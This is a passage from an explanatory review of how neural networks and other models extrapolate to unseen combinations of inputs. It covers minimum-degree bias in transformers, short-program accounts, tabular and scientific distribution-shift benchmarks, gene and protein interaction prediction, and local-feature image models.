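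A network can become linear along each straight path from the origin without becoming additive. For example, a ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂) exactly, and this function is linear along every such path. Its second difference between the baseline (0, 0) and the point (t, t), for t > 0, is t − t − t + 0 = −t, so the interaction grows in magnitude with distance from the data.

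## Which rule networks learn when the training data allow several

A neural network can learn both additive and non-additive rules, so its design and training method determine which rule it applies to cases missing from its training data.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied this choice with rules whose inputs are all +1 or −1. They created an extreme coverage shift by withholding every example with a certain combination of values. They trained networks on the other examples until the error was close to zero, then examined the networks' outputs on the withheld ones.

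### The rule of lowest degree

Any function of such inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of different inputs, each multiplied by a constant. This is its Fourier–Walsh expansion. For a majority vote among three voters, it is the formula given earlier,

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

The *degree* of a function is the number of inputs in its longest product, which is three here. Since x² is always 1, no powers appear, so the degree equals the highest order of interaction.

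To compare functions in more detail, Abbe and colleagues add up the squared constants of the products of each size and list the totals from the largest size down. The list for the majority vote is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). One list is lower than another if it has the smaller number at the first place where they differ. The *minimum-degree rule* is the function with the lowest list among those that fit the training data. There is always exactly one, because if two functions tied, their average would also fit the data and have a lower list.

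Suppose the target is the product x₀x₁ of two inputs that are each +1 or −1, and the training data omit the case where both are −1. At least one input is then always +1, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1, so a rule with no interaction also fits the training data.

| x₀ | x₁ | True rule, x₀x₁ | Minimum-degree rule, x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
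| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 (withheld) | −1 (withheld) | 1 | −3 |

The missing value is calculated in the same way as the courier's missing delivery time, (−1) + (−1) − 1 = −3. But here the true rule is an interaction, so a network that learns the additive rule fails because it uses too few interactions. Simplicity bias caused a similar failure when networks ignored the photographs in joined images.

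In the majority vote, suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The third-order product can then be replaced by second-order ones, and the minimum-degree rule is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2.

If voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, this equals −1 + 2x₃. The true majority is −1 whatever the third voter does. The rule gives −3 when the third vote is −1, which has the right sign, but +1 when the third vote is +1, which has the wrong sign. The sign is wrong because whenever the third vote was +1 in training, at least one other vote was +1 too, so the majority was always +1. The rule extends that result to the withheld case.

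A rule of low degree can also produce very large errors. Abbe and colleagues proved this for parity, the product of k inputs. If each training example contains at most r values of −1, with r smaller than k, the minimum-degree rule has a mean squared error greater than C(k − 1, r)² over all inputs. For five inputs and r = 2, the error is more than 36, while a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1.

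### What theory covers and what experiments found

Abbe and colleagues proved that three kinds of model learn the minimum-degree rule. The most general result concerns random-features models, in which a layer of units has fixed random weights and training changes only how the model combines their outputs. The result requires a suitable activation function and a rule that depends on only a few inputs, and it holds in the limit as first the number of units and then the number of inputs grows. With ReLU units, the preference for low-degree rules is weaker.

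The proof uses the fact that random units respond weakly to products of many inputs. In a typical unit, the squared strength of a product of k inputs is about 1/dᵏ, where d is the total number of inputs. Training that starts from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and a product of k inputs adds about dᵏ times its squared coefficient to the squared size of those weights. When d is large, any available low-degree replacement therefore needs much smaller weights.

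The product x₀x₁ shows how this works. Every function of x₀ and x₁ that fits the three seen cases has the form

(1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + αx₀x₁,

where Abbe and colleagues call α the *leakage*. If a product of k inputs costs exactly dᵏ, the total cost is (1 − α)²(1 + 2d) + α²d², which is lowest at α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)². That is 0.56 with two inputs, 0.12 with 15 and 0.02 with 100. In the withheld case the output is 4α − 3, so even its sign is wrong unless α exceeds 0.75.

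The other two theorems cover linear networks, one for networks with two layers and the other for networks with two or more. One input is always +1 during training, and the network learns that input's effect as part of a constant. Linear networks cannot represent products of inputs, so these theorems do not show how networks learn interactions.

For transformers, the design behind current language models, Abbe and colleagues have experiments but no theorem. They used encoder-only transformers, in which every position can use information from every other. With 15 inputs, the learned rules were very close to the minimum-degree ones on all three tasks in the main experiment. One task was to add up 15 products, each of three neighbouring inputs in a circle, and training left out the cases where the first three inputs were all −1. In those cases the product of the first three inputs is −1, but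 the minimum-degree rule puts 7 in its place. That error of 8 on an eighth of all inputs gives a mean squared error of 64/8 = 8, and the transformers' average was 8.14.

When the three voters were among 40 inputs, transformers also learned the minimum-degree rule for the majority vote, with slight leakage. Ordinary fully connected networks leaked considerably more, and in a separate test their leakage grew with the learning rate.

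*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) still describes the evidence for a minimum-degree preference in transformers as experimental. It proves a bound on transformers' error that grows with the degree of the true rule, but the bound assumes an idealised learner and new data from the training distribution. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result about random starting weights. When inputs are long enough, practically every setting of the weights gives a transformer that has some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, because every flip changes the answer.

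### Exceptions to the minimum-degree rule

The preference for low degree can disappear when a task has few irrelevant inputs. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on the product of four inputs, with one of them fixed at +1. When there were no other inputs, the transformers almost recovered the true product. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the minimum-degree rule.

Leakage also depends on the type of attention. In most language models, each position can use only the positions before it. When Abbe and colleagues built transformers this way and removed the labels that mark each position, the leakage for x₀x₁ was 0.55 when training fixed x₀ and about zero when it fixed x₁. Leakage was large in only two of the eight arrangements they tried, and it never exceeded 0.17 with position labels.

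A clearer exception arises when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer on x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 or 1, using only examples where at least one of the two was 1. The minimum-degree rule is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead learned a rule very close to

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²) / 2.

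This has degree 4, but it is still a second-order interaction because it involves only two inputs. The table compares the rules on the withheld cases.

| Inputs | True product | Minimum-degree rule | Transformer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and −1, in either order | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The transformer's rule is closer to the truth in every row but still mostly wrong. It can also be described much more briefly than by its polynomial, because it equals the smaller of the two inputs for all nine possible pairs of values.

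Other results for inputs that take more than two values are mixed. When the true answer was always 1 and one input stayed at 1 in training, the transformer learned the constant, as the minimum-degree rule predicts. Random-features models sometimes learned rules of higher degree on such data. Pushkin and colleagues proved that these models do learn the rule of minimum degree if their random weights are very small, or if the inputs are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle.

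### Short programs as a rival explanation

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found an exception with ordinary bits. (This team is mainly at Apple and is not the one from Quanshi Zhang's group.) Their task was the conjunction of 20 bits, which is 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Half the training examples were all ones, and the rest had a single zero among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test, the single zero appeared among those five instead.

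The minimum-degree rule does not depend on bits that never change in training. Here the rule is x₁ + … + x₁₅ − 14, which gives 1 for every test example, so it would be right only for the half that are all ones. The transformer was right on 100% of the test examples.

This result counts against the minimum-degree rule, but it does not show that the transformer learned a 20th-order interaction. No example in training or testing contained more than one zero, so the additive rule x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19 would also have scored 100%. The test shows that the network used all 20 bits, but only examples with several zeros could show how it combined them.

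Zhou and colleagues explain the result with RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to steps a transformer can carry out. They propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. The conjunction takes only one line, which searches the earlier positions for a zero and outputs 1 if there is none. Ignoring the last five bits would take extra instructions, so the shortest program is also the correct one. Zhou and colleagues say that neither this reasoning nor the experimental result holds for fully connected networks.

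The same account may explain the result with three-valued inputs, because taking a minimum is a basic operation in RASP-L and a conjunction is the minimum of its bits. Pushkin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier, similar example in which x₁ acts as a pointer. The answer is x₂x₃ if x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ if it is −1. If x₂ is always +1 in training, the minimum-degree rule that fits the data omits x₂ and gives x₃ in the first case and x₃x₄ in the second. This is wrong for half of the inputs where x₂ is −1. The true rule is easier to describe because it multiplies two neighbouring inputs in both cases. A learner that looked for the shortest description could therefore do better.

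Most of the evidence that networks favor rules with short programs comes from tests on inputs longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues wrote short RASP-L programs for counting, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying sequences without repeated symbols. Transformers trained on these tasks handled longer sequences well. The researchers could not write short programs for addition, parity, or copying with repeats, and transformers trained on those tasks failed on longer inputs. Sorting depends on every element of the sequence, so a rule can involve many elements and still extend reliably to new sequences.

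The transformer could learn parity once it wrote down the running result after each relevant bit. Models trained on up to 40 bits then solved 50-bit problems perfectly. This finding fits both accounts, because each step only updates the previous result, which is both a short program and a low-degree rule.

More recent work supports a link between short programs and success on longer inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small trained transformers into programs and removed every part that did not affect the output. They often obtained short, readable programs from the models that worked on longer inputs, but not from those that failed. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings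 of up to 500 if a related language called C-RASP could express the task. On tasks that C-RASP could not express, accuracy fell steadily as the strings got longer.

The program account is harder to use for prediction than the minimum-degree rule, which can be derived from the training data by algebra. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program is probably intractable, and that RASP-L leaves out some things transformers can do, such as numerical calculations on vectors. The choice of language also affects which programs count as short.

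Abbe and colleagues call the conjunction a "boundary case" because every input is relevant, and argue that networks favor low-degree rules again once there are enough irrelevant inputs. Their experiment with the product of four inputs supports this, although they did not report repeating the conjunction experiment with irrelevant inputs added. Zhou and colleagues also see no contradiction between the two accounts, since neither group claims to cover every setting.

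### Changing which rule a transformer learns

If a network fails because of the rule its design favours, changing the design or the training could help. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with a penalty for changing their output when the inputs were reordered. On the circular task, the penalty cut the transformers' error from 8.14 to 0.95, and they mostly recovered the missing third-order product. It worked even though the true rule stays the same only when the inputs rotate around the circle.

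Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, changed how a transformer computes attention. A transformer calculates a score for each pair of positions and converts the scores into weights, which set how much information one position takes from another. They added log σ(M) to each score, where M is a trainable number for that pair and σ(M) lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies each weight by σ(M) before the transformer rescales the weights to sum to one. The researchers initially set M high for pairs that should interact and low for the rest.

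They compared this mask with two methods that put the same attention pattern into the transformer's starting weights. The table gives average accuracy on withheld cases over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary transformer (%) | Pattern in starting weights, two methods (%) | Mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | 0 | 0 and 0 | 100 |
| Majority of three | 60 | 64 and 70 | 100 |
| Circular sum of products | 4 | 59 and 0.2 | 99 |

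All versions classified at least 93% of the seen cases correctly, so tests on familiar inputs would hardly have revealed the difference. The pattern in the starting weights faded during training, while the mask largely kept its pattern. Masks with random or uniform starting values gave no consistent improvement. Networks with a correct mask that stayed fixed during training scored 80% on x₀x₁ and at least 99% on the other two tasks. The benefit therefore came from information about which inputs belong together, not from the extra trainable numbers.

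The ordinary transformers in this study did not learn the minimum-degree rules exactly. For x₀x₁, the minimum-degree rule outputs −3 in the withheld case, which gives a mean squared error of 4 if all four combinations are equally common. An output of −1 there would give an error of 1. The measured average was 1.41. The transformers' 0% accuracy shows that they got the sign wrong, but not that they output −3.

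The mask was less successful on a fourth task, x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, with training limited to cases where x₀x₁x₂ = +1. In those cases each product equals the remaining input, so an additive rule fits perfectly. In the withheld cases each product equals minus the remaining input, so the additive rule always gives the right answer with the wrong sign. The mask lowered the error on withheld cases from 14.98 to 5.44, but always answering 0 would do better, with an error of 1² + 1.25² + 1.5² ≈ 4.81 if those cases are equally common.

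Ma and colleagues use the term "oracle assumption" for the need to know in advance which inputs interact. That knowledge is available for arithmetic and logic puzzles, but much less so for language. A mask designed for one task may also help little with another. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that tuning a transformer's design to a single task greatly improved generalisation, and that these gains could carry over between language data sets but not between algorithmic tasks.

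## Tests on tabular and scientific data

With tabular data, a designer can limit how many columns each term of the model combines. Unlike Ma and colleagues' mask, this limit doesn't require knowing which inputs belong together. No interaction can involve more columns than the limit, so researchers don't have to hide inputs to estimate how many interact.

### A model limited to pairs

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared LightGBM, whose trees can combine many features, with a curve model that combines at most two at a time. The curves are splines, which run through a set of adjustable points, and the model represents each pair of features with a product of two splines. Without these pair terms, the model performed worse on the data sets they tried. Adding three-feature terms required far more computation and brought no clear gain in early experiments.

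They tested the two models on regression data sets from a public collection called TALENT, using only those with purely numerical features. For each data set, they looked for a region of the data that would be hard to predict from the rest:

1. An evolutionary search proposes compact, connected regions inside the cloud of data points.
2. A simple learner trains on the data outside a region and predicts the data inside it.
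3. The search moves towards regions where these predictions are worse, and saves a region each time the learner's R² falls.
4. After five runs, the saved regions in the lowest third of the R² range become the test data.

The simple learner was usually nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outcomes of the most similar training examples. For 12 of the 40 data sets that produced usable regions, it was support vector regression, which fits a smoother function.

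Dimitriadis and colleagues then dropped a data set if both models had an R² below 0 in the withheld regions, if both were above 0.9 there, or if neither reached 0.5 before the shift. The pairwise model's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the remaining 22 data sets, with a mean advantage of 0.247 (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). A bootstrap test, which resamples the data sets many times, gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.006.

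The pairwise model was also more accurate before the shift on 15 of the 22 data sets, so a weak starting point does not explain this result. After the shift, its median lead was 0.14. The table shows R² for six data sets, including the largest win and the largest loss.

| Data set | Pairwise model, before | Pairwise model, after | LightGBM, before | LightGBM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop-Prices | 0.666 | −0.012 | 0.646 | −2.356 |
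| treasury | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.992 | −0.275 |
| concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.478 |
| wind | 0.810 | 0.569 | 0.783 | 0.418 |
| kin8nm | 0.611 | 0.119 | 0.824 | 0.474 |
| Bias-correction | 0.924 | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.748 |

Laptop-Prices and treasury account for much of the mean advantage, which falls to 0.10 without them. The median over all 22 data sets is 0.12. Laptop-Prices should not have been in the comparison, since both models scored below 0 on it after the shift. Removing only that data set leaves a mean advantage of 0.16 and 17 wins out of 21. If each model were equally likely to lose less, 17 or more wins would occur about 0.4% of the time, so the result does not depend on one or two extreme values.

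The result depends on the exclusion rules. The pairwise model lost more performance than LightGBM on 12 of the 18 excluded data sets. Over all 40 data sets, it lost less on 24, and chance alone would produce a majority at least this large about 13% of the time. The worst failures were also among the excluded data sets. On cpu-act and cpu-small, LightGBM's R² fell to about −5.6, while the pairwise model's fell to −111 and −232.

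Dropping data sets that neither model can predict makes sense for comparing the models where prediction is possible, but it hides how badly a model can fail. A tree ensemble's predictions stay close to the range of outcomes in its training data, while a product of two poorly determined curves can go far outside it. Someone who mainly wants to avoid very large errors might therefore prefer LightGBM on this evidence, despite its larger typical loss.

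### A robot arm with eight joints

If limiting interactions ever does harm, it should do so where the true function has many of them. The kin8nm data come from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, and the task is to predict how far the arm's tip is from a target. Dimitriadis and colleagues do not discuss the function behind the data, but geometry gives an idea of it. For an arm that moves in a flat plane and has links of length 1, the horizontal position of the tip is

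cos(θ₁) + cos(θ₁ + θ₂) + … + cos(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₈),

where each θ is the angle of one joint. The second term equals cos θ₁ cos θ₂ − sin θ₁ sin θ₂, which is a second-order interaction. Expanding the last term in the same way gives products with one factor for each of the eight angles, so the interactions reach eighth order.

How much these interactions matter depends on how far the joints move. When the total angle s is small, cos(s) is close to 1 − s²/2, and expanding s² gives only terms with one or two angles, so a pairwise model could do well. On kin8nm, however, LightGBM led the pairwise model by 0.21 even before the shift, while its lead on the other data sets never exceeded about 0.03. After the shift, its lead on kin8nm grew to 0.36. Limiting the model to pairwise interactions apparently left out something the task needed, and the omission hurt performance more in the withheld regions.

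That pattern comes from one data set and doesn't extend to every robot arm. On puma8NH, which comes from a different simulated arm, the pairwise model led both before the shift (0.666 against 0.606) and after it (0.621 against 0.493). A missing interaction also doesn't obviously explain the pairwise model's largest loss, on Bias-correction, because the two models were almost equal there before the shift.

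### Smooth curves and steps

The two models differ in more than the order of their interactions. A decision tree predicts one value throughout a region and jumps to another at its boundary, whereas a spline changes continuously. This difference alone could make LightGBM worse at filling gaps.

Suppose the outcome equals a single input x, and the training data contain no values of x between 0.4 and 0.6. A tree would typically predict about 0.4 in the lower half of the gap and 0.6 in the upper half. Its mean squared error in the gap is 0.0033, which equals the variance of the outcome there, so its R² is 0. A straight line fitted to the same data has an R² of 1. The tree's error cannot come from feature interactions, because there is only one input.

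The pairwise model lost less than LightGBM on 13 of the 16 data sets with regions chosen to be hard for nearest-neighbour regression, and on 5 of the 6 with regions chosen using support vector regression. The first set of regions might be especially hard for LightGBM, because nearest-neighbour regression shares the weakness of trees in averaging training outcomes. The method of choosing regions may therefore affect the size of the pairwise model's advantage, but probably not its direction.

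The study's evidence about complexity has two other limits. It tested only coverage shift, and the pairwise model still uses interactions, so the comparison is between second-order interactions and a mixture of unknown order, not between interactions and none.

An experiment could isolate the effect of interaction order by changing only the maximum number of features a model can combine. Boosted trees make this easy, because a tree with at most k splits on the path to any leaf can combine at most k features. Researchers could train tree ensembles with limits of one, two, three and eight, tune them to similar accuracy before the shift, and test them on the same withheld regions. Repeating the experiment with splines would separate the effect of interaction order from that of smoothness.

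### Short formulas in materials science

An earlier study, *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022), is sometimes read as evidence that linear models extrapolate nearly as well as complex ones. It used nine data sets, six of them about materials, to compare single-feature linear models with random forests and neural networks that used up to about a hundred features. The extrapolation tests divided each data set into clusters of similar examples and kept whole clusters for testing, while the interpolation tests divided it at random.

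The score is the typical error divided by the spread of the true values, so a score of 1 is about as bad as always predicting the mean.

| Test | One-feature linear model | Random forests and neural networks | Splits where the complex models did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The linear model's error was twice that of the complex models when interpolating, but only about 5% larger when extrapolating. The gap narrowed mostly because the complex models' error more than doubled, and neither approach extrapolated well.

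The single feature was not a single measurement, however. For each split, Muckley and colleagues generated 500,000 candidates by multiplying two to five inputs, after raising them to various powers or taking logarithms, and picked the one most closely correlated with the outcome. One formula for the strength of concrete was

(cement^½ · age^¼) / (fine aggregate^½ · water^(3/2)).

This joins four inputs, so it is a fourth-order interaction. A model with few parameters can therefore still depend on a complex interaction. The study is evidence for short formulas but not for low-order ones.

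The way the researchers chose the formula may also have helped the linear model. In the extrapolation test, they selected it on a separate cluster, so it had to work outside the cluster used for fitting. The complex models in the main comparison ran with default settings, without any such selection. When Muckley and colleagues added the selected formula as an input to the complex models, extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases.

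Dimitriadis and colleagues later tested two of the same problems, concrete strength and aerofoil noise, and their results favour simpler models more strongly. Their pairwise model beat LightGBM on both after the shift, by 0.750 to 0.478 and by 0.704 to 0.578. But they removed regions from inside the data instead of whole clusters, which usually requires milder extrapolation.

### Shifts between schools, regions and incomes

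Regions chosen by an algorithm may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, 2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with shifts between real groups, such as schools, regions or income levels. They compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and techniques designed for robustness, and tuned each one in 100 trials.

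Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where well-tuned boosted trees lost a significant amount of accuracy under distribution shift. The losses ranged from 1.3 percentage points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. Choosing tasks this way should have made it easier for other methods to beat the trees, but none did so consistently.

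The correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.81. The size of the drop had a correlation of about 0.7 with how much the share of positive labels changed. Together, original accuracy and the change in label shares explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. This figure doesn't rule out an important effect of feature interactions, because it pools tasks of very different difficulty. Differences between models on the same task could be important and still contribute little to the total variation.

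In TableShift, robustness techniques reduced the average drop in accuracy under shift mainly by lowering accuracy on the original data. A smaller drop alone is therefore not evidence of better accuracy under shift, and the same would be true if the drop shrank after limiting interactions. None of the 19 methods was an additive or pairwise model, so TableShift shows that models with unrestricted interactions can be competitively accurate under real shifts, but not whether restricting interactions would help. Nastl and Hardt's study of causal features does not test this either.

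In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained networks that read a training table as context and make predictions without further training. On three TableShift tasks, they measured how well each network ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reported scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under distribution shift. Networks that ranked cases better before the shift generally did so afterwards too. Loza and colleagues found no inherent robustness advantage in this type of model.

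### Switching on two genes at once

Gene perturbation experiments allow a more direct comparison with an additive model. In these experiments, researchers change the activity of one or more genes and measure how other genes respond. There are far more possible pairs of genes than anyone can test, so biologists want to predict the effects of untested pairs from single-gene results, much like filling in the missing combination of distance and weather in the courier example.

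Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on data from a leukaemia cell line. The experiment had increased the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. Their additive baseline used no data from pairs and added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale.

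Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, partly because interactions were rare. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 interactions, or about 4%. None of the models found those interactions better than a baseline that predicted no change from untreated cells. The deep models were therefore flexible enough to represent interactions but had not learned the right ones.

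A newer network has beaten the additive baseline on some measures. In *OCCAM*, Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the effect of changing one gene. To predict the effect of changing two genes, they apply the network twice, using the cell state predicted after the first change as input for the second. They do this in both orders and average the results. Because the network is non-linear, the second gene's effect can depend on the first.

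The test used 111 gene pairs from the same experiment. Another 20 pairs had been used only to decide which version of the network to keep. The correlation between the network's predictions and the measured changes was 0.853, compared with 0.833 for predictions made by adding the measured single-gene effects, and the network's average error in predicted gene activity was 16% lower. The gain in correlation was 0.026 for the 36 pairs whose effects were furthest from additive and 0.013 for the 36 whose effects were closest to additive.

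A gain on nearly additive pairs cannot come mainly from predicting interactions. Adding two measured effects also adds their measurement errors, and a network that learns from many genes can smooth out some of those errors. The larger gain on less additive pairs suggests that predicting interactions also helped. But the additive baseline was still better at matching each prediction to the correct gene pair, so the better approach depends on the measure.

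A model can avoid mixing these effects by predicting the interaction itself. In *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN*, Haihui Zhang (2026) subtracts both single-gene effects from the effect of the pair and trains a network to predict what remains. Any error in a single-gene effect enters this target with its sign reversed, so a model that sees the same measurements can predict the error instead of the interaction. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, a crude rule scored 0.899 in one data set when inputs and targets came from the same cells, but −0.006 when they came from different cells.

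GrnPFN therefore takes the single-gene measurements in its inputs and those in its targets from separate cells. Its neural network trains on 140,000 simulated experiments, each with its own random network of genes that regulate one another. When given all the available training pairs from the leukaemia cells, it scored 0.603 on unseen pairs, compared with 0.576 for kernel ridge regression, a standard non-linear method, and 0.472 for GEARS, one of the deep models in the 2025 comparison.

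Its advantage was larger when fewer pairs had been measured. With 15% of the training pairs measured, it beat kernel ridge regression by an average of 0.069 across five experiments with genes or drugs. The lead was 0.091 for test pairs whose genes or varying drug had not appeared in any measured pair. Interactions learned from simulated biology can therefore help predict new combinations, whereas the deep models in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' study learned little about interactions from single-gene results and a few dozen pairs. DExtrI also gained on one drug screen by making strong assumptions about how interactions arise.

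### Mutations in the same protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation replaces one of them. Biologists call an interaction between mutations *epistasis*, and its effects can be large. According to The Scientist, in an enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia, more than 60% of pairs of variants that were inactive on their own recovered 80% to 100% of normal activity when combined. If the two losses simply added together, the combination would be inactive too.

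Such cases do not show that interactions usually dominate. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* finds that single mutations and pairs account for virtually all the variation within the proteins it analyses. In 20 experiments, these effects and one overall curve explained a median of 96% of the variation. The curve allows for measurements that level off, for example when a protein is already almost fully stable. Without it, additive effects on stability can look like many high-order interactions in the measured activity. The paper argues that earlier studies also overestimated high-order interactions partly because they measured every mutation relative to one reference protein instead of averaging over many.

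A model's predictions of interactions may be useless even where interactions exist. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) tests this on GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. The data contain 535,917 sets of four measurements, each covering the original protein, two single mutants and the corresponding double mutant. The paper compares the measured interactions with those implied by ProteinMPNN, a pretrained protein model, and finds a correlation of 0.005. Summing the model's scores for single substitutions predicted the double mutants better than its ordinary scores did.

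Models trained directly on GB1 measurements give a more mixed result. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model and several neural networks on single and double mutants. They first tested the models on proteins with three or four mutations, at positions known to interact strongly. All the models were much less accurate than on proteins with one or two mutations, but the linear model did notably worse than the others.

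The ranking changed when the researchers used the models to design proteins. For each model, they searched for sequences with high predicted scores that were 5 to 50 mutations from the original, then made the proteins and measured their binding. At five and ten mutations, nearly all the designs from the linear model and a simple fully connected network bound better than the original protein. Single convolutional networks, which detect patterns shared across the sequence, produced few strong binders at ten mutations.

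The two tests measure different things because a search for the highest prediction tends to find sequences whose quality the model overestimates. A few large errors can therefore ruin the designs even if the average prediction is good. Fahlberg and colleagues also trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' predictions agreed for sequences within two mutations of the original protein but diverged for sequences with more mutations, as one would expect if the training data don't determine the interactions.

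Designs based on the median of the 100 predictions, or on a cautious low estimate, did about as well as those from the linear model, even though the combined models could still represent interactions. Much of the single networks' weakness therefore came from relying on one of many possible extrapolations. The fully connected network could also represent interactions, so its success is not evidence for additivity.

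Sethi and Zou, in *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, come closest to the comparison missing from Dimitriadis and colleagues' study. They built a transformer whose structure limits how many positions can interact, and fitted versions with progressively higher limits to ten protein data sets. Because the basic design stays the same, comparing these versions shows the effect of interaction order more clearly than comparing splines with trees.

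Additive effects explained most of the variation. Interactions among three or more positions explained from almost none to 60% of the remaining variation, depending on the protein. For these proteins, including higher-order interactions was especially useful for predicting sequences unlike those in the training data. This is a coverage shift, where such interactions should do the most harm if relying on them makes a model fragile.

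## Tests on images and text

Photographs and long texts contain many more inputs than a table or a short protein, and a model can combine inputs that lie far apart. A network needs interactions between distant pixels to recognise a cat from the arrangement of its ears, body and tail, but it can recognise one from a patch of fur using only nearby pixels. If relying on wide context makes a model fragile, networks that use only local details should lose less accuracy when the images change.

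### Networks limited to small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that can use only local details. A BagNet divides an image into small overlapping squares, scores each square for every class, and averages the scores. It can combine the pixels within a square in any way, so it still uses interactions among neighbouring pixels. But parts of the image further apart than the width of a square never interact, and a square's position doesn't affect the result.

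The BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs when it used squares 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. A model can therefore classify most of these photographs fairly well without long-range interactions.

Some of the local details were poor evidence, however. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because many of the photographs show an angler holding the fish. This cue would not help them recognise a tench in a river.

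Brendel and Bethge also measured long-range interactions in ordinary networks. They hid separate parts of an image one at a time, then all together. If the parts don't interact, the effect of hiding them all equals the sum of the separate effects. In VGG-16, the two were nearly equal for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts.

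### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To see whether a network could learn to use shape, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept most of the object's shape but made its texture uninformative. The table gives the percentage of images for which the right class was among the top five guesses.

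| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary photographs | Trained on ordinary, tested on repainted | Trained and tested on repainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

The BagNet with the smallest squares loses the least accuracy under the shift, 69 points compared with 77 for ResNet-50, but only because it had less to lose. It is fairer to compare accuracies after rescaling them as Miller and colleagues do. On that scale, a line through the three BagNets predicts that ResNet-50 would score about 8% on repainted images, half of its actual score. Three networks are a weak basis for a line, but ResNet-50, which has the widest view, did better under this shift than its original accuracy would suggest.

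Repainting is designed to destroy local evidence, so it favours networks that can use other evidence. ImageNet-C, which contains images with blur, noise and other corruptions, is a more neutral test. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and repainted photographs reduced its errors on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3% of AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to greater use of shape, which noise, rain and snow disturb less than texture.

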